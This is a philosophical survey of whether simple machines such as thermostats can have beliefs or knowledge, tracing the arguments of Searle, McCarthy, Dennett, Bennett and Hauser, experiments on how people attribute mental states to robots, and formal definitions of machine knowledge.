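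Searle was right that nobody expects surprises inside a metal strip, but we may still have something to learn about belief. People knew that whales breathe air and suckle their young long before they generally stopped calling them fish. They stopped when they changed their minds about which facts matter to being a fish. Searle considered a similar possibility in his response to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He wrote that even if a future science placed people and thermostats on a single continuum, it would still be true that under our *present* concept of belief people have beliefs and thermostats don't. That starting fact is therefore partly a claim about a concept, so evidence about how people use the concept bears on it.

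### What real beliefs are like

Searle then asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. For Searle, real beliefs have direction of fit, propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, which are the conditions under which the belief is true. They can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. He concluded that the thermostat is not a candidate for having such beliefs.

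The first features on this list concern how a belief relates to the world, and a thermostat has something resembling each of them. Its sensor's state should match the air temperature, and we can say at what temperature it does. Whether the resemblance is close enough is a hard question. The other features concern how a believer holds a belief, and a simple thermostat clearly lacks these, since its switch closes at 19 degrees and has no way of closing hesitantly.

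But it is not obvious why a believer must be capable of all this. Searle himself found it natural to ascribe intentional states to apes, monkeys and dogs, and it is hard to say what a dogmatic belief would be like in a dog. A machine can also have some of these features without the others. Suppose a controller has five sensors and runs the furnace at full power when all five register cold, but at half power when only three do. It has something like strong and weak beliefs, though nothing like anxious ones. Requiring every feature on Searle's list may rule out dogs, and if belief requires only some of them, Searle needed to say which.

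McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, had already suggested that Dennett demanded too complete a set of mental states in order to convince sceptics. He compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince people that numbers are worth having. He guessed that much less complete sets were reasonable, and he was not sure that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals. That doubt is in tension with his published criteria, which exclude a plain thermometer only because they require action that serves a goal.

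Searle's remarks about dogs offer a more workable test than his list. He thought we ascribe mental states to a dog for roughly two reasons. We cannot make sense of its behaviour otherwise, and we can see that it is made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. A thermostat meets neither condition. But the first reason concerns our need for an explanation, which is close to what McCarthy called usefulness. On the second, Marshall thought a chimpanzee's physical resemblance to us was a rather weak basis for such a large conclusion.

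Searle's second reason rested on his view that brains have causal powers that produce intentional states, and that only something with equivalent powers could have such states. He thought empirical research would have to determine what else has those powers, and allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might. He also admitted that nobody knew how the brain produces intentional states. Until somebody knows, our confidence that a metal strip lacks the relevant powers rests largely on our prior confidence that it has no beliefs.

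### Degrees of understanding, and zero

Searle's critics argued that understanding comes in different degrees and kinds, and that whether *x* understands *y* is often a matter for decision and not a simple matter of fact. Searle agreed ("of course, of course"). He wrote that he understood stories in English, less well in French, still less well in German, and not at all in Chinese, but that his car and his adding machine understood nothing because "they are not in that line of business". He concluded that a programmed computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his understanding of German.

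Understanding can come in degrees and still be absent in some cases, as Searle's example of his own Chinese shows. He said that he needed only clear cases in which "understanding" applies and clear cases in which it does not. But the existence of degrees does not show that the thermostat clearly lacks belief. Calling it a clear case only repeats the fact he started from, that the thermostat believes nothing. Anyone who treats it as an unclear case instead needs an account of how vague terms work, which is a separate problem.

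McCarthy used a comparison with the number zero to argue that a thermostat can have beliefs. In his reply to Searle, he repeated the comparison, this time likening the thermostat's beliefs to both 0 and 1. He wrote that a formal theory of belief has to cover the simple cases too.

However, McCarthy needs the thermostat to be at 1 rather than 0. If it belongs at 0, the theory covers it by giving it no beliefs, and Searle can agree. McCarthy put it at 1 in his notes on Dennett, adding that it might be at 2. The comparison gives no way to decide whether the thermostat belongs at 0 or 1, but it does show that we cannot refuse it a belief merely because the belief would be trivial.

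### If thermostats believe, what does not?

Searle also argued that if the thermostat has beliefs in exactly the sense that our spouses and children do, then so do most of the other machines in the room, including the telephone, the tape recorder and the electric light switch. In that case, he wrote, "the mind is everywhere." He wanted a science of mind to explain what distinguishes the mind from thermostats and livers, and he objected that a theory that ascribes beliefs to all of them cannot do so.

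The first step depends on a misreading. The sentence Searle quoted from McCarthy said that having beliefs seems characteristic of most machines "capable of problem solving performance", but Searle dropped that condition and kept the word "most". McCarthy protested that he had no pantheistic notion that all machinery believes, and he gave telephones, light switches and calculators as examples of machines he did not mean. He thought we could usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way for someone to express what they know about it, and when the beliefs satisfy axioms like his own. Thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. His example was explaining to a child that if she holds a candle under the thermostat, she can trick it into thinking the room is too hot, and the furnace will go off.

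The candle example shows how ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can be useful. A child who has never heard of a bimetallic strip can work out that the room will get colder and that removing the candle will reverse the effect. But McCarthy's condition refers to what *someone* knows. He observed in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* that people often know things about a thermostat that they can best express in mental terms, while repairmen work from its design and physics. If a thermostat's beliefs depended on who was describing it, the same thermostat would have beliefs for the child but not for the repairman.

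Searle had objected to this. He held that the difference between mental and nonmental systems must be intrinsic to the systems, since otherwise, he argued, any observer could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental. Using his 1979 distinction, McCarthy could answer that what the child knows affects only whether the ascription is useful, while his criteria determine whether it is legitimate. In his reply to Searle, however, he wrote only about useful ascription.

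The rest of the argument from consequences is weak too. If thermostats have beliefs, it does not follow that stones and chairs do. A science can also explain differences using a property that is common. Every physical object around us has mass, and stars differ from planets largely in how much they have. On McCarthy's approach, a person differs from a thermostat in having many more beliefs and other abilities, such as reasoning and introspection. Searle's complaint does count against the view that a single belief is enough to make something a mind, but McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time to avoid that view.

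### Tools as extensions of our purposes

Searle held that thermostats believe nothing, but he also explained why people talk as though they did. We say that a door "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell, that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle regarded such remarks as metaphors. He thought we find it natural to speak as if our tools shared our intentionality because they are extensions of our purposes, but that nothing of philosophical interest follows from this.

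In his response to the commentaries, Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to actual mental states, from observer-relative ascriptions of intentionality. Saying that Carter believes he can win the election describes Carter's psychology, whereas saying that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining describes how German speakers use it. The sentence has only derived intentionality, which a thing has when it is about something because people design, use or interpret it that way. Searle put the thermostat in the same class as the sentence because we designed it to serve our purposes, and it performs a function that we would otherwise perform using our own beliefs and desires.

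That last point best explains how we talk. A hammer extends our purposes as much as a thermostat does, but nobody says that a hammer thinks the nail is loose. An automatic door, however, replaces a doorman, and a thermostat replaces someone who notices the cold and stokes the boiler. We tend to use mental terms for tools that respond to their surroundings roughly as a person doing the same job would.

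McCarthy could accept this explanation and add that the similarity is what makes the terms appropriate. Explaining why people say something does not show that it is false. A dog may be hungry even if we call it hungry partly because we know what hunger makes us do. The comparison with the German sentence is also limited, because "Es regnet" would mean nothing without speakers, but if everyone forgot about a thermostat, its strip would still bend with the temperature and its switch would still control the furnace. There might, however, no longer be any standard by which the strip's position counts as right or wrong.

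### The calculator that thinks

Searle mentioned adding machines alongside thermostats, and the philosopher Larry Hauser later took their side. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, debated the matter in papers that they had first presented in 1991. Hauser called his calculator Cal and argued as follows:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

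Most people accept the premises and deny the conclusion. One way to do this is to say that "calculates" has a different sense when we apply it to Cal, which is Searle's claim about metaphor applied to one verb. Hauser answered that if someone proposes an ingredient of thinking that Cal lacks, we should reject the proposal if it implies that people don't think either, or that we could never tell whether they do. He thought consciousness failed this test, because each person can verify it only in their own case.

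Others might say that calculating counts as thinking only when it belongs to a larger set of mental abilities. Hauser imagined programming his laptop, Sparky, to do arithmetic by the same procedures as his pocket calculator, Cal. He thought it would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also do other things.

Searle granted that his desk adding machine can calculate but denied that it has any intentionality, so he would instead have accepted the second premise and rejected the first. William Rapaport, a computer scientist, also focused on the first premise, which he found ambiguous. In a minimal sense, something thinks if it exhibits at least one mental ability. In a maximal sense, it must exhibit all or most of them, which Rapaport took to be roughly what a machine needs to pass the Turing test by conversing as a person would. He judged the argument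 sound but unexciting on the minimal reading. On the maximal reading, the first premise is false, because a thing can do arithmetic without having most other mental abilities.

One could draw the same distinction for belief. A thermostat might believe that a room is too cold in a minimal sense, which requires only a state that varies with the temperature and controls the furnace, but it would believe nothing in a maximal sense, which requires everything on Searle's list. This explains how McCarthy and Searle could mean different things by "belief", but it does not settle their disagreement, since Searle would deny that the minimal sense is a sense of "belief".

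We also can't simply put a thermostat in Cal's place, because Hauser's argument relies on how obvious it is that calculating is thinking. It is not at all obvious that switching on a furnace at 19 degrees is believing. The machines also differ in what they respond to. Cal can do something that people regard as intellectual, but it responds only to its keys. The thermostat responds to the state of the room, although it can do very little. This difference may be why McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats but left calculators out.

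### What people mean when they say a machine believes

Searle's claim about metaphor is partly about speakers, so experiments can help test it. In *Commonsense Concepts of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Bryce Huebner (2010) gave each participant a description of either a human or a robot, with either a human brain or a computer processor. He asked how far they agreed that this character had a simple belief about arithmetic and that it felt pain. Participants were about equally willing to ascribe the belief in all four cases, but less willing to ascribe pain to the robot with a processor than to the human with a human brain.

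This goes against Searle's prediction. He agreed that we would ascribe intentional states to a robot that behaved just like us, but he thought we would stop once we knew that a formal program produced the behaviour. Huebner's participants knew about the processor and still ascribed beliefs. The results are closer to the intuitions that Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist, reported in his commentary on Searle. It did not bother him much to hear that a computer knows or understands something. He found belief a little harder to accept, and love, rage and pain much harder.

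Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, studied how people explain a robot's behaviour. They showed participants 35 short sequences of photographs of iCub, a robot the size of a small child. For each sequence, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation and one that mentioned mental states. On a scale from 0 for fully mechanical to 100 for fully mental, the average was about 41, which leans slightly towards mechanical explanations.

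Neither experiment involved anything as simple as a thermostat, and people may be more inclined to use mental language about a robot with a face than about a metal strip. People can also agree with a sentence without taking it literally, as when someone agrees that the sun is trying to come out but doesn't believe that it has intentions.

A better test is what else speakers will infer. Someone who says that a dog thinks it is dinner time will expect it to go to its bowl, and perhaps to look elsewhere if the bowl is empty. Someone who says that the thermostat thinks the room is too hot expects the furnace to go off and probably nothing more. Another test is to give one verb two subjects. "Her aunt and the dog both think it's dinner time" sounds normal, whereas "Her aunt and the thermostat both think it's cold in here" sounds like a joke at the aunt's expense. These examples give Searle some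 support, but they can't replace an experiment.

Even good evidence about how people use words could not show whether thermostats have beliefs. If people mean "thinks" literally when they talk about thermostats, Searle is wrong to call it a metaphor, but the speakers might still be wrong about thermostats, as people were when they said literally that the sun goes round the earth. Usage matters more to his starting fact, because he defended it by appealing to our present concept of belief, and how competent speakers apply a word is good evidence of the concept they have. Huebner's results suggest that this concept does not require a biological brain, but not that it extends to thermostats.

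### The light switch

Another objection is that such talk can be useless even if it isn't false. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham did not object in general to ascribing mental states to machines. In *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993), he proposed writing programs in terms of states such as beliefs and commitments. But he pointed out that we could describe even a light switch as a very cooperative agent. On this description, the switch can transmit current whenever it likes, but does so exactly when it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham found this description coherent but thought it gained us nothing, because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

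Shoham's light switch is a problem for McCarthy, who had said that he did not mean to include light switches, because it seems to meet his criteria about as well as the thermostat does. Its belief about what we want arises from an input and leads to action that serves the goal of pleasing us. The belief can even be false, as when someone leans on the switch by accident. One difference is that the thermostat senses the results of its own action as the room warms up, but McCarthy's criteria do not mention feedback. Unless he added a feedback requirement, he would have to accept that ascribing beliefs to a light switch is legitimate, though useless.

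The objection that talk of belief adds nothing is weaker against the thermostat than against a light switch, because some people learn something from being told what the thermostat "thinks". It let the child with the candle predict what the furnace would do without knowing what was inside the box on the wall. She would learn nothing from being told what a light switch believes, because she already knows that it turns on the light.

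## Dennett's account of belief as a predictable pattern

The child with the candle correctly predicted what the furnace would do by asking what the thermostat would think. McCarthy took such successes to show that ascribing beliefs is useful, and treated whether it is legitimate as a separate question, whereas Dennett made predictive success the test of belief itself. The idea goes back at least to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), but his best-known statement of it dates from 1981.

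### Three predictions about one thermostat

Suppose a thermostat has thresholds at 19°C and 21°C, the furnace is off, and the room has cooled to 19.3°C. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system like this will do next.

Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. For an older thermostat, this means measuring the metal strip, working out how fast it is losing heat to the air, and calculating when it will bend far enough to close the switch. This method is tedious, but in principle it always works, even on a broken device.

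When we take the design stance, we ignore what a thing is made of and assume it will behave as its designer intended. If a thermostat is set to 20 and the manual gives a band of one degree on either side, we can predict that the furnace will come on at 19. In Dennett's example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The assumption fails if somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, and we then have to go back to the physics.

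Taking the intentional stance toward a thing means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. A thermostat ought to want the room at the temperature on the dial. It ought to believe the relevant truths that its experience has made available, in this case that the room is colder than the dial setting, so we predict that it will turn on the heat.

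Each strategy needs less information than the one before but assumes more, and the added risk is easy to see with a thermostat. Dennett wrote that the device will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. A rational agent that wanted 20 degrees would presumably do this at 20, but our thermostat waits until 21. We could ascribe to it a dislike of frequent switching, but we would have to look at the design to learn how wide a temperature band this dislike produces.

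The intentional stance works to some extent on a great many things. Dennett's examples include a clam that believes there is danger about and keeps its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. He also recommends that gardeners in places with late spring storms plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and describes an electrician who told him how to protect a water pump by offering the lightning a more obvious path to the ground. Dennett admitted that these examples were a mixture of serious attributions of belief, metaphors and perhaps outright frauds. But he refused to begin by separating real believers from things we merely treat as believers, because he thought the task would either never end or have to be ended arbitrarily.

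### The lectern

Dennett had earlier tried to avoid the question of real belief. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a 1978 passage in which Dennett called the success of the intentional stance a pragmatic matter, to be settled "without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". On that view, crediting a thermostat with beliefs only means treating it as if it had them, and nobody need object to that.

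*True Believers* claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to being a believer than being "reliably and voluminously" predictable in this way. On this account, believing a particular thing, such as that the room is too cold, means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

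This definition doesn't specify what goes on inside the believer. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just as a woman called Mary does. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally's program reaches the same results by a different method. The same beliefs and desires predict what all three will do, so on Dennett's view all three have them. Searle's reminder that a thermostat is a hunk of metal therefore has little force against Dennett, because on his view whether it has beliefs depends on how it behaves.

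The definition seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose we treat the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that it stays put, and it does. If this makes the lectern a believer, then the same reasoning makes everything a believer.

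Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose beliefs and desires for it that fit. The stance does help a householder who doesn't know how a thermostat works to predict it, but it adds nothing for an engineer who does know. Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. He answered that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

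That partly meets Searle's demand that the difference between minds and other things lie in the things themselves. But it also weakens the case against counting the lectern as a believer, since it is just as objective a fact that the stance would predict the lectern perfectly. Dennett's account must therefore exclude the lectern by requiring that behavior be "voluminously" predictable. Attributing beliefs to the lectern yields only one prediction, however often we repeat it. By contrast, if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, we could predict dozens of consequences, down to the letters that people would write to newspapers about the editorials. The thermostat is much closer to the lectern. It is reliably predictable, but hardly voluminously so, because it only opens or closes a switch.

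### Stripping the thermostat down and building it up

Dennett's main argument about the thermostat concerns what its beliefs could be about. "Going along with the gag", as he put it, he first granted it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that it should turn on the boiler when it wants more warmth.

He then took most of this back. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaced the words with letters. The device can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. Nothing in the controller settles what the letters stand for, because with a different sensor and a different output the same controller could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. One could fill in the letters like this:

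| Controller attached to | A | F | G | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a boiler | the room | hot | cold | turn on the boiler |
| a water supply | the tank | full | empty | open the inlet |
| an engine | the train | fast | slow | open the throttle |

The argument works best when the controller is a separate part. In many older thermostats, the metal strip is both the sensor and part of the switch, so the controller would still respond to temperature if someone moved it to a train. The strip establishes that F has to do with heat, but not what A is, since it would work equally well in an oven or a greenhouse.

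Dennett then enriched the device with an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He gave it enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gave it more to do, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

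The state we called "the A is too G" can now arise from a cold sensor, the sight of someone shivering, or an inference from the date. It also leads to more than one action and serves as a premise for further conclusions. An interpretation has to make sense of all these connections together. "The tank is too empty" no longer fits, because shivering people are no evidence about a tank and weather stripping doesn't fill one. Dennett put this in terms of models, where a model assigns things in the world to the letters so that the system's internal states make sense. Each new connection rules out some models, until in practice only one is left, though in principle there could always be others. In a note, he credited McCarthy with the comparison to a cryptogram, which has fewer possible solutions the longer it is.

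A simple controller carries on as before if someone disconnects it from a boiler and attaches it to a train. The enriched device, which can see and hear, would detect that the room had gone and change its internal state. Dennett thought that when a system's organisation and its surroundings constrain each other this tightly, we naturally say that the system contains a representation of the world.

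Dennett's series starts with a simple thermostat, whose representation makes minimal demands on its surroundings. It moves through fancier thermostats, whose representations are more demanding, and then household robots, before ending with humans: "Finally you reach us." He adds no new kind of ingredient at any step, and he concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a system first really represents the world.

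In Dennett's view, surroundings help settle what a belief is about, for people as well as thermostats. A thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because someone has attached the thermostat to it. To make the same case for people, Dennett used the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet Twin Earth, which matches ours in everything we can detect. If you believe that the boiler is on, your belief is about the boiler in your cellar and not its twin, though you couldn't tell them apart. A thermostat could be moved to almost any warm box without detecting the change, but you would notice a move unless your new surroundings copied nearly everything in the old ones.

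The series explains well how content becomes more specific, but it is weaker as an argument that the simple thermostat has any content at all. It shows that one cannot point to the step at which belief begins, but belief could still be absent in the simplest system and present in the most complex. Dennett counted the simple thermostat as a believer because the intentional stance works on it, so whether it counts depends on how well the stance has to work, and compared with what.

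### What a Martian physicist would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett. Suppose Martians arrive who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They predict our behaviour by tracking subatomic particles, and can calculate days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to ascribe a belief to anyone. If a thermostat is not really a believer because an engineer can predict what it does without ascribing beliefs to it, it seems to follow that for the Martians we are not believers either.

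Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares. A Martian who does not see that they have this in common has failed to understand the market, however good the predictions.

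Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the whole drive, including a near collision five miles away, and cannot understand how the Earthling managed with so little information. Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as having beliefs.

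*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the patterns are objective but concludes from the Martian example that whether a system has intentions depends on the observer's abilities. Dennett instead concluded that the patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them", and that the Martians' cleverness does not remove them.

But this reply is much weaker for the thermostat than for the stockbroker. Sunlight, a candle or a room full of guests can each make a thermostat turn off the furnace, and a Martian would see at once that they all do this by warming the strip. Once the Martian had noted the two temperatures at which the switch moves, there would be no further pattern for it to find.

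### Bar codes and compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what makes a pattern real without appealing to anyone's abilities. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white, which gives five black bars, and then adding different amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious in the cleanest rectangle and have vanished in the noisiest.

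One can transmit any of these rectangles by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. For the cleanest, the instruction "ten black, ten white" and a list of exceptions make a much shorter message. For the noisiest, the list of exceptions is so long that the message is no shorter. Dennett, drawing on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, holds that a pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

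The saving shrinks gradually as errors become more likely. If each dot has a one in a hundred chance of being the wrong colour, an ideal code needs about 73 bits on average to record the errors. If the chance is one in four, it needs about 730 bits, so the bars save less than a fifth of the message, and if the chance is one in two, it needs all 900.

Dennett applied the test to belief using Conway's Life, the grid of cells in which McCarthy had imagined robots. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of Life cells. Predicting its next move from the grid's rule would require calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who treats the computer as a player that wants to win only has to look for a good move, and will usually be right. This approach avoids just as much calculation with people. We predict that someone will duck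 when we throw a brick at them, without tracing the light to their eyes or the signals along their nerves.

A method of prediction that saves this much work is worth using even if it makes some mistakes. How many mistakes are acceptable depends on our purposes, and Dennett thought that two people could reasonably choose differently. Jones might bet on a person's behaviour using a simple interpretation that is often wrong, while Brown uses an elaborate one that is wrong less often but takes more work. They could disagree about what the person believes and both get rich. Dennett held that both patterns would then be real, and that no deeper fact would settle which beliefs the person really had. The same presumably applies to a thermostat at 20 degrees with the furnace burning. Two belief predicates fit McCarthy's criteria. According to one, the thermostat believes that the room is OK, and according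 to the other, it believes that the room is too cold. On Dennett's view, there need be no fact about which is right.

How much beliefs compress a thermostat's behaviour depends on how detailed a prediction we want. In Henzinger's equations for a heated room, the furnace switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If we ascribe to the thermostat a desire for 20 degrees, we might predict that the furnace will be on whenever the room is colder than that and off whenever it is warmer. This prediction is right 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, because the furnace stays on as the room warms from 20 to 21 and stays off as it cools from 20 to 19. The ascription does better on coarser questions, such as whether the furnace will run more if someone leaves a window open.

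We can correct the prediction by saying that the thermostat keeps believing the room is too cold until it warms to 21, and too hot until it cools to 19. Given a record of the room's temperature and the switch's starting position, this description lets us work out every position of the switch, and it is far shorter than a minute-by-minute list. The thermostat's beliefs are therefore a real pattern by the test in *Real Patterns*. Unfortunately, the lectern's beliefs also pass that test, because "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a day's record of the lectern's positions.

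To rule out the lectern as a believer, we have to compare the beliefs attributed to it with other short descriptions as well as with the complete list. "It never moves" is shorter than any description that mentions the centre of the civilised world, and it predicts just as well. The same comparison counts against the thermostat, because its corrected beliefs only restate its three-line switching rule in mental terms.

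### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett made this comparison into a condition on belief. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considered a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We can say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room at that temperature. We can also say that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and explain this without mentioning goals or beliefs. Since one mechanism covers everything the talk of goals covers, Bennett concluded that the mechanical account should prevail and that the goal-based account, though instructive, is false.

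His unity condition, roughly, is that a system has genuine beliefs and desires only if there is some class of its inputs and outputs that

- falls under a single intentional account, on which the system acted each time because it thought that this was the way to get a certain kind of thing, and
- does not fall under any one mechanistic generalisation.

A mechanistic generalisation links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, with a few adjustable quantities such as distance and direction. The behaviour of an animal hunting for food can easily fall outside any such generalisation. The animal may respond to a smell on one occasion and a sound on another, and it may run, dig, climb or keep still. These episodes probably have only one thing in common, which is that the animal had evidence that it could get food by doing what it did. Knowing this lets us predict that it will go after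 a rabbit somehow, which we could not predict from a list of its reflexes.

A thermostat fails, because the only input that matters is the temperature at its sensor and the only output is the position of a switch. Bennett thought our reactions to animals support such a verdict. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly and to think this will get it. If we found that one fairly simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we would be inclined to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

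The condition concerns how many mechanisms there are, whether or not anybody knows about them. Bennett clarified this after Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when we discovered how it worked. So the child's ignorance of the metal strip does not give the thermostat beliefs. Her ignorance may excuse her for talking as if it had them, but Bennett thought it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if we had no better justification for ascribing beliefs to one another.

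The enriched thermostat probably meets Bennett's condition. He did not require variety in both inputs and outputs, so it might be enough that the device turns on the boiler in response to a cold sensor, a shivering guest or a spoken complaint. He accepted that the condition is a matter of degree, so some cases are intermediate. But in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he insisted that some things can still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale", and thought the condition would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

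It is not always clear what counts as one mechanism. Suppose a manufacturer adds an electronic sensor to a thermostat in case the metal strip fails. Cold air can now start the furnace in two ways, but it would be strange if a backup sensor brought the device closer to having beliefs. Bennett could answer that both sensors respond to temperature and so receive the same kind of input. The enriched thermostat is a harder case because a single program may combine what its eye, ear and thermometer register, and an engineer could reasonably call that program one complicated mechanism.

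### What Dennett can answer

Dennett (1993) made a similar point when replying to Bennett in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He wrote that one theorist's unifying concept is another's inflated shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", or fixed responses to stimuli. Where we say that an animal seeks food, for example, a sceptic may say that it has one reflex for smells, another for sounds and so on. Dennett also rejected the idea of a genuine intentional system that others only approximate. Engineers themselves range from the doltish and habit-bound to the brilliant, and he saw no point on that range where genuine responsiveness to reasons begins. A system that always did what its reasons required would be an ideal that nothing meets, like a frictionless bearing.

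Bennett and Dennett agreed that the thermostat is a better example than an ordinary drinks machine. Bennett thought that a thermostat displays the bare skeleton of belief and desire because it does something that brings about its goal, whereas nothing a drinks machine does gets coins into it. In *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), Dennett described the thermostat as about the simplest artefact that can sustain even a rudimentary interpretation from the intentional stance. He had also written that nothing without a great deal of internal complexity could be an intentional system "of any interest", and Bennett wanted to replace those words with "a genuinely intentional system". They therefore still disagreed about whether the thermostat is an intentional system, which Bennett denied and Dennett accepted, though he thought it was one of no interest.

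Bennett's argument does not fully support his conclusion that the intentional account is *false*. A rough description can still be true when a better one exists, and the bars in Dennett's rectangles are still there if somebody finds a cleverer way of encoding the dots. But Dennett sometimes reasoned as Bennett did. Bennett quotes him as writing that a very simple mechanical explanation of an animal's behaviour "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". If that holds for animals, it presumably holds for thermostats too.

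In *True Believers*, Dennett claimed that designers made thermostats easy to understand and operate from the intentional stance. He could use this to explain why the stance works on them. But the explanation relies on what the designers wanted, and it would apply just as well if talk of a thermostat's beliefs were only a convenience for the user.

Dennett also cannot just choose the description that predicts most accurately, because that would always be the physical one, and people would have no beliefs either. *Real Patterns* gives him a better standard, which weighs a description's accuracy against the work needed to predict with it. A physical description of a person is more accurate than a list of the person's beliefs, but it takes so much work that nobody could use it. A thermostat's switching rule is at least as accurate as any list of its beliefs and takes less work. By this standard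 people have beliefs and the simple thermostat does not, which is close to Bennett's result.

The standard need not give a sharp boundary, and Dennett's series of increasingly complex thermostats suggests that it won't. As we add senses and actions, the mechanical description grows longer much faster than the intentional one, and at some stage it is no longer the easier of the two to use for prediction. A thermostat that orders fuel because somebody has told it that a guest is cold is probably past that stage. Finding where the stage falls is partly a matter of calculation, and researchers have since proposed formal versions of the intentional stance that could be used to attempt it.

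## Knowing as reliable correlation

McCarthy, Searle and Dennett disagreed mainly about belief. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a definition of knowledge that does not require belief, so a machine could know things without believing anything. Without such a definition, knowledge might seem harder for a thermostat to have than belief, since it also requires truth.

*Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two ways of deciding what a machine knows. On the usual view in AI at the time, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence stating that fact, or can derive one from other sentences it stores. A thermostat stores no sentences, so on this view it knows nothing. On Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, what a machine knows depends on how its states are related to the states of its surroundings.

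### What a closed switch knows

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, put the definition in plain terms. A component of a system knows a fact if that fact is true in every possible situation in which the component is in the state it is in now. If we write *d*(*w*) for the device's state in situation *w*, then

the device knows *p* in *w* if *p* is true in every possible situation *w*′ such that *d*(*w*′) = *d*(*w*).

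A simple example is a device with one threshold instead of a thermostat's usual two. Its switch is closed when the sensor reads below 19°C and open otherwise, and the reading is always within 0.5°C of the air temperature at the sensor. In every possible situation where the switch is closed, the air there is below 19.5°C. The closed switch therefore knows that the air is below 19.5°C. It does not know that the air is below 19°C, even when the air is at 15°C, because the switch could also be closed when the air is at 19.3°C and the sensor reads 18.9°C.

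The switch of an ordinary thermostat knows less about the present. If it closes when the sensor reads 19 and stays closed until the reading reaches 21, a closed switch knows only that the air is now below 21.5. It also knows that the air has been at 19.5 or lower at some time since the sensor last read 21. The sensor has many more states than the switch. When it reads 17, it knows that the air is between 16.5 and 17.5.

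What the switch knows about the room depends on how air temperature varies within it. Suppose that in every possible situation, every part of the room is within one degree of the air at the sensor. The closed switch of the one-threshold device then knows that the whole room is below 20.5 degrees. If we add situations in which someone leaves the front door open and a cold draught reaches the sensor, the switch is closed while the rest of the room could be at any temperature. It then no longer knows anything about the temperature of the room as a whole. This is true even on still days with the door shut, because the definition covers every possible situation.

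| Situations we count as possible | What the closed switch knows about temperature |
|---|---|
| accurate sensor, well-mixed air | the air at the sensor is below 19.5°C and the whole room is below 20.5°C |
| the same, plus cold draughts | only that the air at the sensor is below 19.5°C |
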